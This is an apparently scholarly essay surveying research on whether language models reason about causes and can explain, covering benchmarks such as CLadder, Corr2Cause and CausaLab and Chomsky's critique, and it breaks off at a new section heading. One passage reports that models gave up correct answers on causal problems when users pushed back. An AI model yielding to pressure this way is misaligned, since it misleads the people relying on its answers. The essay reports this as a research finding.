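A model can learn about experiments without performing any during training. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *At 87, Pearl is still able to change his mind* suggested that ChatGPT learns people's decision-making, as well as their knowledge, by imitation. Andrew Lampinen and colleagues tested a similar idea in 2023. According to Xun's summary in *Evidence-Type Competition* (2026), agents trained on purely passive data can learn strategies for discovering causes, provided that they can intervene when tested later. Explanations in ordinary language helped them generalise even when two possible causes had always occurred together in training.

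Lampinen's result is consistent with the premises that the agents only observed during training and that observation alone doesn't settle what causes what. It is evidence against the inference from those premises to the conclusion that observation can't teach causal reasoning. A medical student can learn from books how to run a trial, but not whether a drug that doesn't exist yet will work. Once the drug exists, the student can run the trial to find out. Passive training may likewise teach a method for getting the missing evidence later. That method doesn't help a model that has to answer a question about an unfamiliar system without being able to experiment.

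Having experimental evidence isn't the same as using it, as Xun's own experiments show. Xun trained small transformers on simulated worlds in which a hidden common cause could distort the correlations. In the 50 test worlds, X and Y were negatively correlated although raising X actually raised Y. The prompt contained four records from a world and asked what Y would be if someone set X to a given value. The models differed in which kind of record they saw:

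| Records in the prompt | Worlds with the direction right | Worlds with the direction reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Four observations | 7 | 29 |
| Two observations and two interventions | 18 | 19 |
| Four interventions | 41 | 4 |

In the remaining worlds the predicted effect was close to zero. The failures with four observations are unsurprising, since so few observations don't determine the effect. The failures on mixed prompts are more informative, because those prompts included experimental results and the model still often followed the correlation. When Xun deleted the observations from such prompts, without any further training, the model got the direction right in seven of nine worlds. Evidently it could use experimental results, but the observations interfered. Xun also found that increasing the share of interventional examples in training from none to all didn't improve the direction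 of the answers when the prompt contained only observations.

These networks had at most about a billion parameters and learned only from simulated numbers, so we can't infer from them how often a leading assistant would make the same mistake. But they show that adding experiments to the training data doesn't guarantee that a model will reason well about causes.

### Agents that adapt and agents that act

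Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent that keeps making good decisions under a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. The closer its decisions are to the best possible, the more accurate the model must be. The proof reconstructs the causal model from the agent's choices, so it shows that the agent has this information but not how the agent stores it.

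This doesn't refute any of the premises about learning from text, but it means that a system trained only on text that adapts this well would show the conclusion to be false. The theorem is just as useful to a critic, because anyone convinced that text can't supply a causal model can infer that no system trained on text alone will adapt well when conditions change. Both sides can accept the proof, but they disagree about how well language models actually adapt.

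The remaining reply is that language models do more than observe. A model that can run software can change a line of a program, run it and get the result, which is an intervention in Pearl's sense. Developers also train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, rewarding them for code that passes its tests, so these models learn partly from the results of their own actions. Pearl told Mackenzie that reinforcement learning reaches "level one and three-fourths". He said a chess program can learn that one move leads to checkmate more often than another, but it can't infer anything from this about a third move it hasn't tried, or combine what it has learned about two actions to predict the effect of doing both.

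Pearl's objection holds for a learner that has only a record of which actions succeeded. A language model has also been trained on text about how things work. If it has tried two settings of a program separately, it may be able to predict from the program's manual what will happen when it uses both. This answer to Pearl depends on his concession that text contains causal knowledge.

A model can even test some counterfactuals on a computer, by rerunning a program with the same random numbers and one input changed. This is like keeping U fixed in the xor example while changing X, and no drug trial can do it. A model can test much less outside the computer. It can't assign people to smoke for thirty years, so for such questions it has to rely on other people's studies, as most doctors do.

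## What tests of causal reasoning have found

Experiments can help decide whether language models merely recite other people's conclusions about causes. In some tests, a model must identify which things cause which, and it can do this from memory. In others, it must work out what follows from stated premises, or infer causes from data, sometimes by experimenting. Success on these other tests is less likely to come from recitation, provided the test doesn't give away the answers.

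### Known causes and effects

In 2023 Emre Kıcıman and colleagues gave language models pairs of variables and asked which was the cause and which the effect. Altitude and temperature would be such a pair. An objection is that people had already written down the answers. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?*, object that tests like this treat a model as a store of knowledge, so the results depend on what the training text happened to cover. Zhang, Bauer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Causality with Large Language Models*, thought that the models of that year could answer from existing causal knowledge, much as a panel of experts could, but couldn't yet discover new causal facts satisfactorily. Both sides would therefore predict good scores on familiar pairs.

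Surprising facts make a slightly better test. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) asked models about the effects of policies. On the harder questions, where guessing would score 33%, they were right 68.2% of the time when the effect was obvious and 69% when it was counter-intuitive. A model that only repeated what sounds plausible should have done much worse on the counter-intuitive ones. GPT-4.1 did, scoring 43.2%, but GPT-5.2 did far better. This counts against the idea that newer models just repeat popular opinion, but they could still be repeating research, since a model trained on a surprising study could give the right answer from memory.

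Experimenters can also test a model on text that is newer than the model. Chi and colleagues (2024), cited by Roy and Parbhoo, built questions from recent news and concluded that strong scores on earlier tests largely reflected memorisation. This supports the view that the models of the time were causal parrots. But a lower score on new text can come from missing background knowledge as well as from poor reasoning. A person who had missed a year's news might also do worse on questions about it.

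### CLadder

A program can invent problems that don't rely on known facts. The program behind CLadder, a dataset that Zhijing Jin and colleagues released in 2023, picks a causal diagram and some probabilities, turns them into a short story with a yes-or-no question, and calculates the answer. According to *CRAwDAD* (2025), the dataset has 3,160 questions about association, 3,160 about intervention and 3,792 about counterfactuals. An association question might ask whether students who drink more coffee get better marks, an intervention question whether making students drink coffee would improve their marks, and a counterfactual question whether Bob, who drank coffee and scored 85%, would have scored less without it.

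Guessing scores about 50%. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) gives the original results as 52.2% for GPT-3.5 and 62.0% for GPT-4. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) used the same program to generate 9,866 new questions, and current reasoning models regularly scored over 90% on them.

Clarke and colleagues doubt that this improvement has much to do with causal reasoning. They trained a random forest, a simple statistical classifier, on superficial features of the questions, and it scored 87%. Many questions about interventions include the probability of an outcome with and without some treatment, and the task is to say whether the treatment would make the outcome more likely. Comparing the first two numbers nearly always gives the right answer, even when the question contains seven numbers. This shortcut would fail on the imaginary drug whose takers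 survived more often although giving it to everyone would increase deaths, but CLadder evidently produces few such cases.

A model could have picked up these patterns from the many copies of CLadder online. Clarke and colleagues trained four small models that had probably never seen CLadder. All four scored between 52% and 64% before training, over 80% after 2,000 examples, and over 94% after 16,000. The smallest learned about as fast as one ten times its size, as one would expect if they were learning something simple.

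The researchers also tested five leading models without the description of the causal diagram, which the questions seem to need, and scores fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Clarke and colleagues infer that the models weren't reasoning formally. But if comparing two numbers usually works, a good reasoner who had to guess the diagram would usually get the right answer too, so the small loss is better evidence about the test than about the models.

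Removing some or all of the numbers left accuracy 11 to 21 points above chance, although Clarke and colleagues expected it to fall to 50%. That expectation is too low when only one number is missing. If two probabilities are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, someone who sees only one can be right 75% of the time by guessing that the other is smaller when the visible one exceeds ½ and larger otherwise. This strategy doesn't explain the models' success when every number is missing. In that case, they must have used the story, the wording or patterns they had learned.

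Other results are harder to reconcile with sound reasoning. GPT-5.2 always answered one question correctly, but almost always got it wrong after "hard" was deleted from "hard-working". It answered a nearly identical question with other variable names correctly only 8% of the time. *Caliper* (2026) replaced the names in CLadder's intervention questions with neutral ones, and the scores of five open models fell by an average of 7.6 points. The models it lists are small and scored only 58% to 65% before the change, so they had little ability on these questions to begin with.

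Clarke and colleagues' last result is that leading models scored close to chance, between 48.6% and 52.2%, on CounterBench, a similar test of counterfactual reasoning, while the random forest scored 79.1%. This is puzzling on either view, because the models should have done better whether they had learned to reason about counterfactuals or had learned the same shortcuts as the random forest. High scores on CLadder are consistent with both recitation and reasoning, and anyone who uses them as evidence of reasoning first has to explain why a classifier that cannot reason about causes gets 87%.

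### A Corr2Cause problem, solved by hand

Corr2Cause, the test that Jin, Liu and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses letters instead of stories. Each item lists which variables correlate and which are independent, then proposes a causal claim. The answer is yes only if the claim is true in every causal diagram that fits the list. The following item uses the test's format, with some redundant statements left out. A closed system, meaning one with no hidden variables, contains A, B, C and D:

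- A correlates with C and with D.
- B correlates with C and with D.
- C correlates with D.
- A is independent of B.
- A and D are independent given C, and so are B and D.

Does C directly cause D? The solution uses the PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, on which Jin and colleagues based the test:

1. Draw a line between every pair of variables, then erase the line between any two that are independent, either outright or given something else. This removes A–B, A–D and B–D and leaves A–C, B–C and C–D.
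2. Look at A–C–B. If C caused both A and B, or passed an effect from one to the other, A and B would correlate. They don't, so both arrows must point into C: A → C ← B.
3. Look at C–D. If D caused C, it would be another separate cause of C, like B, and A and D would not correlate. They do, so the arrow must be C → D.
4. Only one diagram remains, and in it C directly causes D. The answer is yes.

Suppose the system contained only A, C and D, with the same relations among them. Three diagrams would fit: A → C → D, A ← C → D and A ← C ← D. In the last, D causes C, so the answer would be no. Correlations can settle the causal question in the original system because the test supplies causal assumptions, including that nothing is hidden, that causes don't run in circles, and that no two effects cancel out exactly. This is consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem.

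### Scores on Corr2Cause

The dataset has 207,972 items about systems of two to six variables, of which 1,162 form the test set. Since only about 15% of the test answers are yes, a program that always answered no would be right 85% of the time. Jin and colleagues therefore report an F1 score:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The F1 score combines precision (P), the share of the model's yes answers that are correct, and recall (R), the share of the true yes items that it finds. Always answering no scores 0, and tossing a coin scores about 20. Of the 17 models tested, the best scored 33.4 and GPT-4 scored 29.1. Even these scores slightly overstate the models' ability, because answering yes to everything, as one version of GPT-3 did, scores 26.4.

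Models scored much higher on Corr2Cause after training on its items. RoBERTa-Large, a small model from before the chatbot era, reached 94.7. The researchers then changed the letters in the test items, replacing A with Z, B with Y and so on, which left the logic the same. RoBERTa-Large's score fell to 67.9, and it fell to 55.5 when they reworded the causal claims instead. The score of GPT-3's largest version fell from 85.5 to 47.0 when the letters changed. These models had learned surface features of the test, which is good evidence for the sceptics, but only about models that are now very old.

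Reasoning models did much better. *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar, 2025) reports scores of 64.6 for DeepSeek-R1 and 66.3 for o3-mini with a single prompt. Splitting the work into four prompts, one for each stage of the algorithm, raised the scores to 79.8 and 83.8. With the four prompts, o3-mini identified almost perfectly which variables were linked. Its accuracy fell in the later stages, when it had to orient the remaining arrows and judge whether the claim held in every diagram.

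The prompts spelled out the PC algorithm, so these scores measure how well the models carry out a method, not whether they would have thought of it. Still, applying a general method to particular premises is different from reciting a causal fact. Earlier, Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues (2024), in *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation*, had led five models through the algorithm one question at a time. The models' scores improved, and the results held up when the researchers renamed the variables or rephrased the questions. This is more direct evidence against recitation, because renaming the variables had made earlier models fail.

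Newer models don't always score higher. GLM-5.1, a reasoning model from 2026, scored 34.2 unaided in Roy and Parbhoo's experiments, about half of what o3-mini had scored a year earlier. One possible reason is that Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar, who tested o3-mini, explained the algorithm in their prompt. The figures also may not be comparable, because Roy and Parbhoo report using 7,524 test items, while the standard test set has 1,162.

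### Analysing new data

In practice, analysts seldom get a list of independences. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) tested twelve language models on data analysis and let them write and run code. Each problem included an invented story and a table of data from a hidden structural causal model, often with noisy measurements. Some questions had no answer, and the language models were supposed to say so.

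In one story, farmers receive a subsidy for irrigating their land. Whether they irrigate also depends on how easily water passes through the soil, which nobody has measured and which affects erosion too. Comparing irrigated and unirrigated fields therefore won't show how much erosion irrigation causes. Because the subsidy affects erosion only through irrigation, it can help estimate irrigation's effect, but at best only on fields whose owners would irrigate because of the subsidy. Estimating the average effect across all the fields requires further assumptions.

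Every model could work out the causal diagram from the story almost without error. The most common reasoning mistake was to claim that an effect could be determined from the data when it couldn't, usually because of a variable like the subsidy. GPT-6 Astra did best on questions with a definite right answer, including those where the right answer was to abstain. It passed 96.1% of them on an exam modelled on real problems and 90.4% on a harder one. Claude Fable 5.1 passed 68.6% and 85.4%. It scored lower on the easier exam partly because safety filters blocked some answers. For the harder exam, Leban and colleagues had removed problems that set off those filters.

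Some models answered nearly every answerable question correctly but declined to answer only about half of the unanswerable ones. All twelve were also overconfident about their estimates, giving 95% ranges that contained the true value less than 95% of the time. In three-quarters of the cases where the range missed the true value, the estimate was about right but the range was too narrow.

These results are strong evidence that the models weren't merely reciting. The problems were new, so no training text could contain the answers, and the results were stable when the researchers changed the stories and variable names but kept the problem the same. The models surely learned their statistical methods from text, but so do human analysts. The models still fail to judge when a method doesn't apply.

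A model may also reach the right conclusion and then abandon it. Chang and Geng pressured five mostly older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to change their answers. The models gave up correct answers 30.1% of the time on causal problems and 2.1% of the time on school mathematics. Part of this difference may come from the method, because the pressure was a wrong hint in the mathematics problems and objections after the first answer in the causal ones. Giving in is a failure of performance and doesn't show that the model couldn't work out the answer.

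### Choosing experiments

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CausaLab*, let models run experiments in an imaginary laboratory. A crystal has properties such as temperature and radiation, which affect one another and its resonance frequency according to hidden equations. A typical equation has the form

frequency = b + w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

where each p is a property that directly affects the frequency. The equations change from one episode to the next. The model sees some earlier measurements, adjusts the properties of one crystal, and then has to predict the frequency of a second crystal from its other properties. It also has to draw the causal diagram. GPT-5.2, which newer models have since replaced, obtained these results with six variables:

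| Evidence | Correct predictions | F1 for the diagram (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Observations only | 92% | 0.47 |
| Observations and experiments | 80% | 0.80 |

Yang and colleagues take the first row as a sign that correct predictions don't require the right causal model. They are right, but this isn't a weakness specific to language models, because even a perfect statistician could predict correctly with the wrong causal model. Suppose that radiation raises temperature and that only temperature affects the frequency. Anyone who can read the second crystal's temperature can predict its frequency without knowing whether radiation affects temperature or the reverse.

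The second row is evidence against recitation, since GPT-5.2 recovered much of the structure of a system that existed nowhere else. It was less reliable on larger systems, and with seven variables its predictions were right 64% of the time. Many failures came from stopping too early. In the smaller systems, models typically left about half of their permitted experiments unused, and in failed runs they settled on equations that contradicted measurements they had already made. Asking models to check against the data once before giving a final answer raised accuracy on four-variable problems from 48% to 60%.

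When the researchers gave GPT-5-mini the results of a well-chosen series of experiments instead of letting it choose its own, its accuracy on four-variable problems rose from 48% to 90%, but its diagrams got worse. It apparently used the results to fit the equation for the frequency and learned less about the rest of the system.

Conventional software can still find causes better than language models do. The *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (2026) let models set variables to chosen values a limited number of times, then required them to draw the causal diagram. The PC algorithm, combined with a simple rule for choosing experiments, had an F1 score of 42.7%, compared with 31.7% for the best language model and 23.6% for random guessing. The algorithm tended to leave out arrows, while the language models added false ones. Models that had statistical tools often ran no experiments. Because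 random guessing scores so high, the best model's lead over it is only weak evidence that language models can discover causes.

In Roy and Parbhoo's system of imagined experiments, a separate program uses each of the language model's answers to update the probability of each diagram. It multiplies the probability of every diagram that predicted the answer by 0.9 and that of every other diagram by 0.1, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If two diagrams start out equally likely and only one predicts the model's answers, that diagram is nine times as likely as the other after one answer and 81 times as likely after two. This method is sound if the answers are independent, but the model may repeat a mistake, and the program would then give the wrong diagram a high probability.

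The program also accounts for much of the results. With its help, the Corr2Cause score of LLaMA-7B, a small model from 2023, rose from 26.8 to 72.6, although the model had answered yes to nearly every question in Jin and colleagues' test. The gain is evidence of what the combined system can do, but much weaker evidence of how well the language model itself reasons about causes.

### Counterfactuals within a prompt

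The counterfactual question in the xor example required working out U for one occasion and keeping it fixed while changing X. Miller, Schölkopf and Guo (2025), in *Counterfactual reasoning*, tested whether small networks could learn to do this from the numbers in a prompt. In their main experiment each prompt had its own hidden rule of the form

y = βx + u

where β was the same throughout the prompt and u was a chance amount that differed from case to case. The network saw several pairs of x and y, and had to say what y would have been in one of those cases if x had been different.

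Suppose we estimate from the pairs that β is 2, and that in the actual case x was 3 and y was 7. Then u must have been 1, because 7 = 2 × 3 + 1. If x had been 5, y would have been 2 × 5 + 1 = 11. Someone who ignored the actual case and used the average value of u, say 0, would answer 10.

A 12-layer GPT-2-type transformer came close to the smallest possible error once the prompt contained enough pairs. Older kinds of network also learned the task, but needed more pairs. Attention lets a network combine information from different positions in the prompt, and transformers without it did no better than always guessing the average. More layers helped, and so did more varied training data, even when the test data followed a different distribution. The method also worked for some curved relationships and for sequences of quantities that change over time.

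Each test used new values of β and u, so the networks can't have been repeating memorized answers. This refutes the claim that a transformer can't carry out counterfactual inference at all. It is weak evidence that models learn to do so from ordinary text, because the researchers trained these networks on the correct counterfactual answers, which no record of real events contains. The task was also easier than many real ones. Because u is added, it can be calculated from β and one observation, whereas in the xor example even experiments did not determine the answer.

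## The argument that models predict but do not explain

Working out what would have happened in other circumstances is only part of explaining why something did happen. *The False Promise of ChatGPT* (Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull, 2023), an essay published in the New York Times about three months after ChatGPT's release, denied that language models can do either.

### The falling apple

Suppose you are holding an apple and you let go. "The apple falls" is a description, and "The apple will fall if I open my hand" is a prediction. According to Chomsky and his co-authors, an explanation adds a counterfactual claim, such as that any such object would fall, and a reason, such as the force of gravity or the curvature of space-time. Someone who has the explanation can say that the apple would not have fallen but for gravity. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

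1. To explain something, one must say why it happened and what could not have happened.
2. Language models describe and predict, but they posit no causal mechanisms or physical laws.
3. They learn languages that no human could learn as easily as real ones, so they can't tell the possible from the impossible.
4. They don't propose explanations and then use criticism to eliminate the bad ones.
5. Therefore language models can't explain.

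The claim about mechanisms is true of the pretraining objective, which rewards only accurate prediction. A network trained this way may still represent mechanisms, and the experiments on planetary orbits gave mixed evidence on whether it does. The claim is false of the text that models write, which often describes mechanisms and laws.

Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, reject a similar inference about grammar, that models can represent only strings because they learn from strings of words. They call this the "String Statistics Strawman". By the same reasoning, people who learn a language by hearing it could represent only sounds.

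Chomsky and colleagues also predicted that a model might well misinterpret "John is too stubborn to talk to", which means that nobody can reason with John. The model would take it to mean that John won't talk to people, by analogy with "John ate", which means that John ate something. Current assistants interpret the sentence correctly.

They also claimed that such programs can't explain the rules of English syntax. Futrell and Mahowald tried a puzzle that other linguists had set for models. In it, "glart" is both a kind of alien and a verb for pleasing, and the question is whether "Glarts glarts glart glarts glarts" is grammatical. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the intended answer. It added that the answer might change if the verb's subject were the one pleased, as with "like", rather than the one doing the pleasing, as with "please". This is only one prompt, and the puzzle was already in print, but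 the added point does explain some of the grammar.

### What philosophers have taken explanation to be

In 1948 Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed that to explain an event is to derive it from laws and particular facts. Suppose the apple starts 1.2 metres above the floor. Ignoring air resistance, the law of falling bodies gives the time it takes to land:

t = √(2d/g) = √(2 × 1.2 / 9.8) ≈ 0.5 seconds

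On this account, the same derivation predicts the fall if someone gives it beforehand and explains the fall if they give it afterwards. Anyone who accepts the account therefore can't contrast prediction with explanation as sharply as Chomsky does, although a prediction read from a table of past falls still wouldn't explain anything. A model's written answer meets the standard if its laws and facts are true and its derivation is valid.

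The standard is too easy to meet. When the sun is 30 degrees above the horizon, a 10-metre flagpole casts a shadow of about 17.3 metres. One can derive the shadow's length from the pole's height, or the height from the length, but the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is that tall. A model, like a student, could therefore write a flawless derivation without explaining the result.

Michael Friedman and Philip Kitcher later argued that science explains by unifying, which means deriving many facts from a few principles or patterns of argument. Newton's theory of gravity, for example, covers both a falling apple and the Moon. The Moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as the apple is, so the Earth's gravity should be 60², or 3,600, times weaker there. Dividing the apple's acceleration of 9.8 metres per second squared by 3,600 gives about 0.0027 metres per second squared, which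 is the acceleration that keeps the Moon in its orbit.

A model can write this out, and the answer is part of a unified body of physics wherever the model got it. It is harder to show that the model itself has unified the two cases. The transformer that predicted orbits without learning Newton's law gave a different wrong formula for each sample of solar systems, rather than one formula for all of them. A model that gives one good answer about the Moon could still be relying on similarly inconsistent formulas.

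James Woodward's 2003 account is closest to what Chomsky and colleagues say about the apple. Woodward holds that an explanation shows how the outcome would have differed if someone had intervened on its causes. The equation for the apple does this well, since it shows that the same fall would take about 1.2 seconds on the Moon's surface, where g is about 1.6 m/s². Woodward's account also deals with the flagpole, since making the pole taller would lengthen the shadow, but lengthening the shadow by moving the light wouldn't make the pole taller.

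"Because of gravity" answers few what-if questions on its own, so a tester has to ask more of them, such as what would happen if someone let go of the apple under water. It would rise, because apples float. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) tests models on counterfactual questions and turns each answer into a diagram of the causes and effects it states.

### Producing an explanation and grasping it

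All these accounts are about what an explanation contains, so a model's text can qualify as an explanation regardless of what happens inside the model. A physics textbook contains sound explanations without understanding them, and a child can recite that apples fall because mass bends space-time without knowing what that means.

On an ability-based account, someone grasps an explanation if they can apply it to new cases and notice when it doesn't apply. On a model-based account, they must also represent how the outcome depends on its causes. Chomsky and colleagues say of the apple explanation, "That is thinking", but this describes a person who grasps the explanation better than it describes the written sentence.

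Most of the early replies addressed what Chomsky had literally written. A LessWrong post, *chomsky on chatgpt link*, objected that anyone who had spent time with ChatGPT knew it could give causal explanations. The psychologist Gary Marcus defended Chomsky in *Caricaturing Noam Chomsky*, arguing that mostly correct output needn't come from understanding. If 80% of what a simple table of word frequencies produced was grammatical, he argued, nobody would say the table understood grammar. A commenter on Marcus's newsletter insisted that language models can't know anything, but reported that ChatGPT had answered the apple question fully, adding the acceleration and other physics unprompted.

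These were anecdotes, but today's assistants easily answer the apple question and variants such as those about the Moon and the water. Critics reply that the text is borrowed. Chomsky and colleagues accused ChatGPT of "plagiarism" and called it a kind of "super-autocomplete" that summarises the standard arguments.

An experiment on much older models fits this description. Zečević and colleagues asked them whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers, and the models wrongly chose the metal. But when the prompt attributed that answer to most people and then added "but in reality", GPT-3 completed the sentence correctly, with the two weighing the same. Whether GPT-3 gave the right answer depended on the wording, as one might expect if the model was continuing a familiar kind of passage. Zečević and colleagues also warn that some of their questions about everyday physics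 may have been in GPT-4's training data.

However, nearly everyone who explains a falling apple by gravity has borrowed the explanation too. Borrowing is a good reason not to credit the model with the theory, but it doesn't make the explanation unsound or show that the borrower fails to grasp it. Testing for grasp requires cases that the source doesn't cover, so the results on invented systems are better evidence than any answer about apples. GPT-5.2 recovered much of the causal structure of an imaginary laboratory that no text had described. But models from 2024 and early 2025 often failed to apply concepts they had defined correctly. These results suggest that grasp varies by model and by topic.

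### Conjecture and criticism

Chomsky and colleagues follow the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that scientists look for "powerful and highly improbable theories". Such a theory rules out a great deal, so it could easily have turned out false. Aristotle's view that apples fall because the ground is their natural place does not explain why the ground is their natural place. Einstein's theory of gravity seems much less likely at first but explains much more. Chomsky and colleagues argue that a system that deals only in probabilities will never choose the improbable theory.

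This argument confuses the probability of a theory with the probability of text. "Mass bends space-time" may be an improbable theory in Popper's sense, but it is a very probable way to continue "According to Einstein, apples fall because". Predicting likely text therefore doesn't stop a model from stating bold theories that people have already written down, though it might make inventing new ones harder.

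They also complain that machine learning systems can learn both that the earth is flat and that it is round. But people can also learn what flat-earthers believe without agreeing with them. The complaint has more force against a base model, because pretraining rewards it for predicting the text of a flat-earth forum just as it does for predicting the text of an astronomy textbook. Post-training favours the true answer, but much of the criticism that corrects the model then comes from human raters.

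Their demonstration was a conversation about whether it would be moral to make Mars habitable. ChatGPT listed arguments on both sides and replied that, as an AI, it had no personal perspective. But they say that its programmers had restricted it from contributing anything new to controversial discussions. If so, the conversation shows the effect of the restriction and is weak evidence of what the model could have done without it.

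The models in the imaginary laboratory conjectured and criticised on a small scale, by proposing equations and running experiments. They were worse at criticism, but they improved when reminded to check their equations, so they could criticise, though badly.

### Impossible languages

The claim about impossible languages has been tested most directly. Linguists call a language impossible if no child could acquire it in the ordinary way, and their usual examples have rules that count words. Hunter (2024), in *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones*, explains why English questions don't follow such rules. "The dog that will chase the cat will bark" becomes a question when the second "will" moves to the front. In "The dog in the corner will chase the dog that will bark", the first "will" moves instead. In both cases the "will" that moves belongs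 to the main clause, so the rule depends on the sentence's structure and no counting rule can replace it.

Chomsky holds that an innate universal grammar restricts children to rules based on structure, which helps them learn quickly from little data. He and his co-authors wrote that language models learn possible and impossible languages "with equal facility". They cited one 2020 experiment in which Jeff Mitchell and Jeffrey Bowers trained recurrent networks, an older design, on unnatural text such as partly reversed sentences. The networks still learned to make verbs agree with their subjects.

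Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission*, tested the claim on GPT-2 small, a design from 2019. They altered a collection of English text meant to resemble what a child encounters, and trained new networks from scratch on each version, five per language. Each altered language had a control version that was English or very close to it. They measured learning by how well the networks predicted new sentences in the same language. The surprisal of a token is

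S(token) = −log₂ P(token | earlier tokens)

Perplexity is 2 raised to the average surprisal. A perplexity of 8 means the network's average uncertainty is equivalent to a choice among eight equally likely tokens.

| Change to the English text | Difficulty for GPT-2 |
|---|---|
| A new random order for every sentence | Hardest |
| One fixed scrambled order for each sentence length | Next hardest |
| Scrambling within groups of 3, 5 or 10 tokens | Harder for larger groups |
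| Reversing all or part of the sentence | Slightly harder than the control |
| Marking a verb as singular or plural four words or tokens later | Very slightly harder than the control |

Networks trained on the control versions always did best. Kallini and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 learns a language more easily when words that help to predict one another are close together, as they usually are in human languages.

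The researchers looked more closely at the counting rules, which produce sentences like "He clean his very messy bookshelf S", where S marks the verb as singular. Networks trained on these languages learned where to expect the marker, but less well than control networks trained on a language that puts it right after the verb. The researchers then copied a network's activations from a sentence with a plural subject into the same sentence with a singular one. These edits showed that all the networks carried the subject's number forward in the same way, though the control network learned to do so sooner. The results refute the claim that GPT-2 learns possible and impossible languages with "equal facility", but they also show that it can learn a rule that supposedly no child could.

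### Which languages are impossible?

Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, argue that the impossible languages GPT-2 struggled to learn were hard for uninteresting reasons. Random shuffling leaves no word order to learn, and a different scramble for each sentence length amounts to many languages at once. They put more weight on the impossible languages that GPT-2 learned almost as easily as English. Futrell, Mahowald and the others who ran the original study can fairly reply that GPT-2 still learned English more easily, but the objection undermines the most dramatic results.

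Hunter objects to the comparison itself. In the control language the marker comes right after the verb, and in the counting language it comes four words later, so the languages differ in distance as well as in whether the rule counts. A better comparison would put the marker at a distance from the verb in both. One language could place it after the verb's object, as a rule based on structure might require ("He clean the bookshelf S with glee"), and the other could place it four words after the verb ("He clean the bookshelf with glee S"). If the second language were harder for networks to learn, that would be much better evidence of a human-like preference.

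It isn't even clear that people meet the standard. *No Such Thing as a General Learner* (2024) describes an early experiment in which researchers taught Berber and an invented language with impossible rules to Christopher, a man with an exceptional gift for languages. *Language Re-generation* (2026) objects that one person is weak evidence for a general boundary. Futrell and Mahowald point out that volunteers in a 2003 brain-imaging study learned an impossible version of Italian about as quickly and accurately as the real one. Defenders of universal grammar stress that the real and impossible rules engaged different brain regions. Hunter allows that people might learn a counting rule with mental abilities other than the language faculty. If so, learning such a rule can't by itself distinguish a model from a person.

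Later studies differ on the basic result. In *Anything Goes?*, Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 on 12 languages and found that it nearly always learned the real language better than altered versions of it. The exception was Italian, where swapping neighbouring tokens made no significant difference. The separation between real and altered languages was weaker across languages, since real Russian, Turkish and Arabic were harder to learn than English scrambled in groups of three.

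Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, made 54 comparisons in nine languages and found that models learned the real language better in only 28, about what chance would give. They used different tokenization and training settings from Kallini and colleagues, which might explain the different results. Findings on reversed text also vary between studies. Kallini and colleagues found it slightly harder to learn than the control, while Ziv and colleagues found no advantage for the real language over its full reversal in seven of nine cases. In *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026), GPT-2's final prediction error on reversed text was more than twice its error on ordinary text. Because the results depend so much on the set-up, they are poor evidence of which languages a network is suited to learn.

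All these experiments used GPT-2. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Makes It Possible*, included larger models, and the gap shrank. The figures are the increase in perplexity over the matching control:

| Altered language | GPT-2 | Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the sentence reversed | 9.9% | 2.9% |
| Marker four words after the verb | 32.9% | 1.2% |
| Random order | 83.9% | 39.3% |

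Jia and colleagues take this as support for Chomsky's side. But the larger models had already learned English before they saw the altered text, so they may have needed only to learn how it differed. That would be different from learning the altered language as a first language, as a child would.

In *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025) tested whether a trained model's probabilities separate ungrammatical sentences from merely odd ones. They gave eight models variations on "John was craving a glass of cold water". The models assigned a lower probability to "cold laptops", which is grammatical but nonsensical, than to the ungrammatical "water cold". Low probability is therefore not a reliable sign of bad grammar, though a model might represent grammar in some other way.

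Kallini and Potts (2025), in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible*, propose using models' successes and failures to find out which biases help with human languages. That is a sensible use of the experiments, but it has little to do with whether models can explain. What a system can learn is different from what it can recognise as impossible. A linguist could learn a language with counting rules and still explain why no community speaks one. Even if models learned every language equally easily, they might still be able to give that explanation.

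### Is a language model a theory of language?

Steven Piantadosi argued in 2023 that language models refute Chomsky's approach to language, because they learn grammar without the innate principles that approach requires. Kodner, Payne and Heinz reply in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* that children learn from far less data, and that a scientific theory must provide explanations people can interpret as well as predictions. Futrell and Mahowald agree that models don't replace linguistic theories but think they can suggest new ones. Ziv, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*, find the models' help "quite limited" at present. This dispute is about whether a network explains language to us, as a theory does. A network that doesn't could still write a good explanation of why apples fall, just as a physicist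 can explain it even though the physicist's brain isn't a theory of physics.

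## The argument that models cannot invent a new explanation

Some critics say that language models can't invent a new explanation. Nearly everyone who explains why an apple falls learned the explanation from someone else, but someone had to think of it first. The physicist David Deutsch bases his argument on his view of what intelligence is. Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, bases his on how Einstein arrived at his theory of gravity, general relativity.

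### What the data contain

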